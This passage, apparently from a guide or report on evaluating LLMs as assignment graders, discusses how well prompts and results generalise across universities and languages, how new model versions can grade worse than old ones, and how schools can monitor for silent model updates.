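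The test can also expose changes that seem sensible but don't work. Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid bunching marks in the middle of the scale. The instruction improved none of the models and increased Claude's average error by 0.21 marks.

#### Other institutions

The prompts that did best at one university did not reliably do well at another. Correlations between pairs of universities' rankings of the 27 prompts ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median of about zero. Some of this variation is probably noise, because only 27 of the assignments behind the Cambridge ranking had a complete set of marks. Agreement with human marks on the 608 test assignments also varied, with a best QWK of 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan.

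The models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and only 12% of that gap came from different proportions of strong and weak students. The rest must come from the assignments, the students' writing or the marking conventions. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the human marks may also have been less consistent at some universities. A good result at one university is therefore weak evidence that a model will grade well at another.

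#### Other languages

Researchers often check a judge in English and then use it in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* describes a judge that grades dialogue in five languages, though its creators compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight of the 33 papers in the survey reported no comparison with human or other reference labels, and three of those eight used judges in languages with little training data.

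The survey ends with a checklist of questions for authors and reviewers. They cover whether researchers tested the judge in every language they used it for, gave confidence estimates for each, had people evaluate at least some of the material, allowed for disagreement between evaluators, and tried more than one judge. They also cover the human evaluators' language skills and expertise. A school can use nearly all of these questions as they stand, but none covers the language of the instructions. A study could therefore satisfy the whole checklist with a single English prompt, even though the survey lists inconsistent results across prompt languages among its main concerns.

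#### New models

A newer model may grade worse with the same prompt. In the comparison by Rangel and Davalos, QWK fell from 0.60 with GLM-5.2 to 0.50 with GLM-5.3, and from 0.50 with MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.39 with its successor, M3. It rose from 0.43 to 0.49 between two versions of Kimi. A school can't always keep the old model, because the provider may withdraw it. Seven of the 18 open models disappeared from the researchers' hosting service before they could measure what those models cost to run.

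Providers can also update a model without changing its name. A school can watch for this by recording the model version and date with every mark and regrading a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. If more marks change than usually change between two runs, the school should repeat the full test before grading anyone else.
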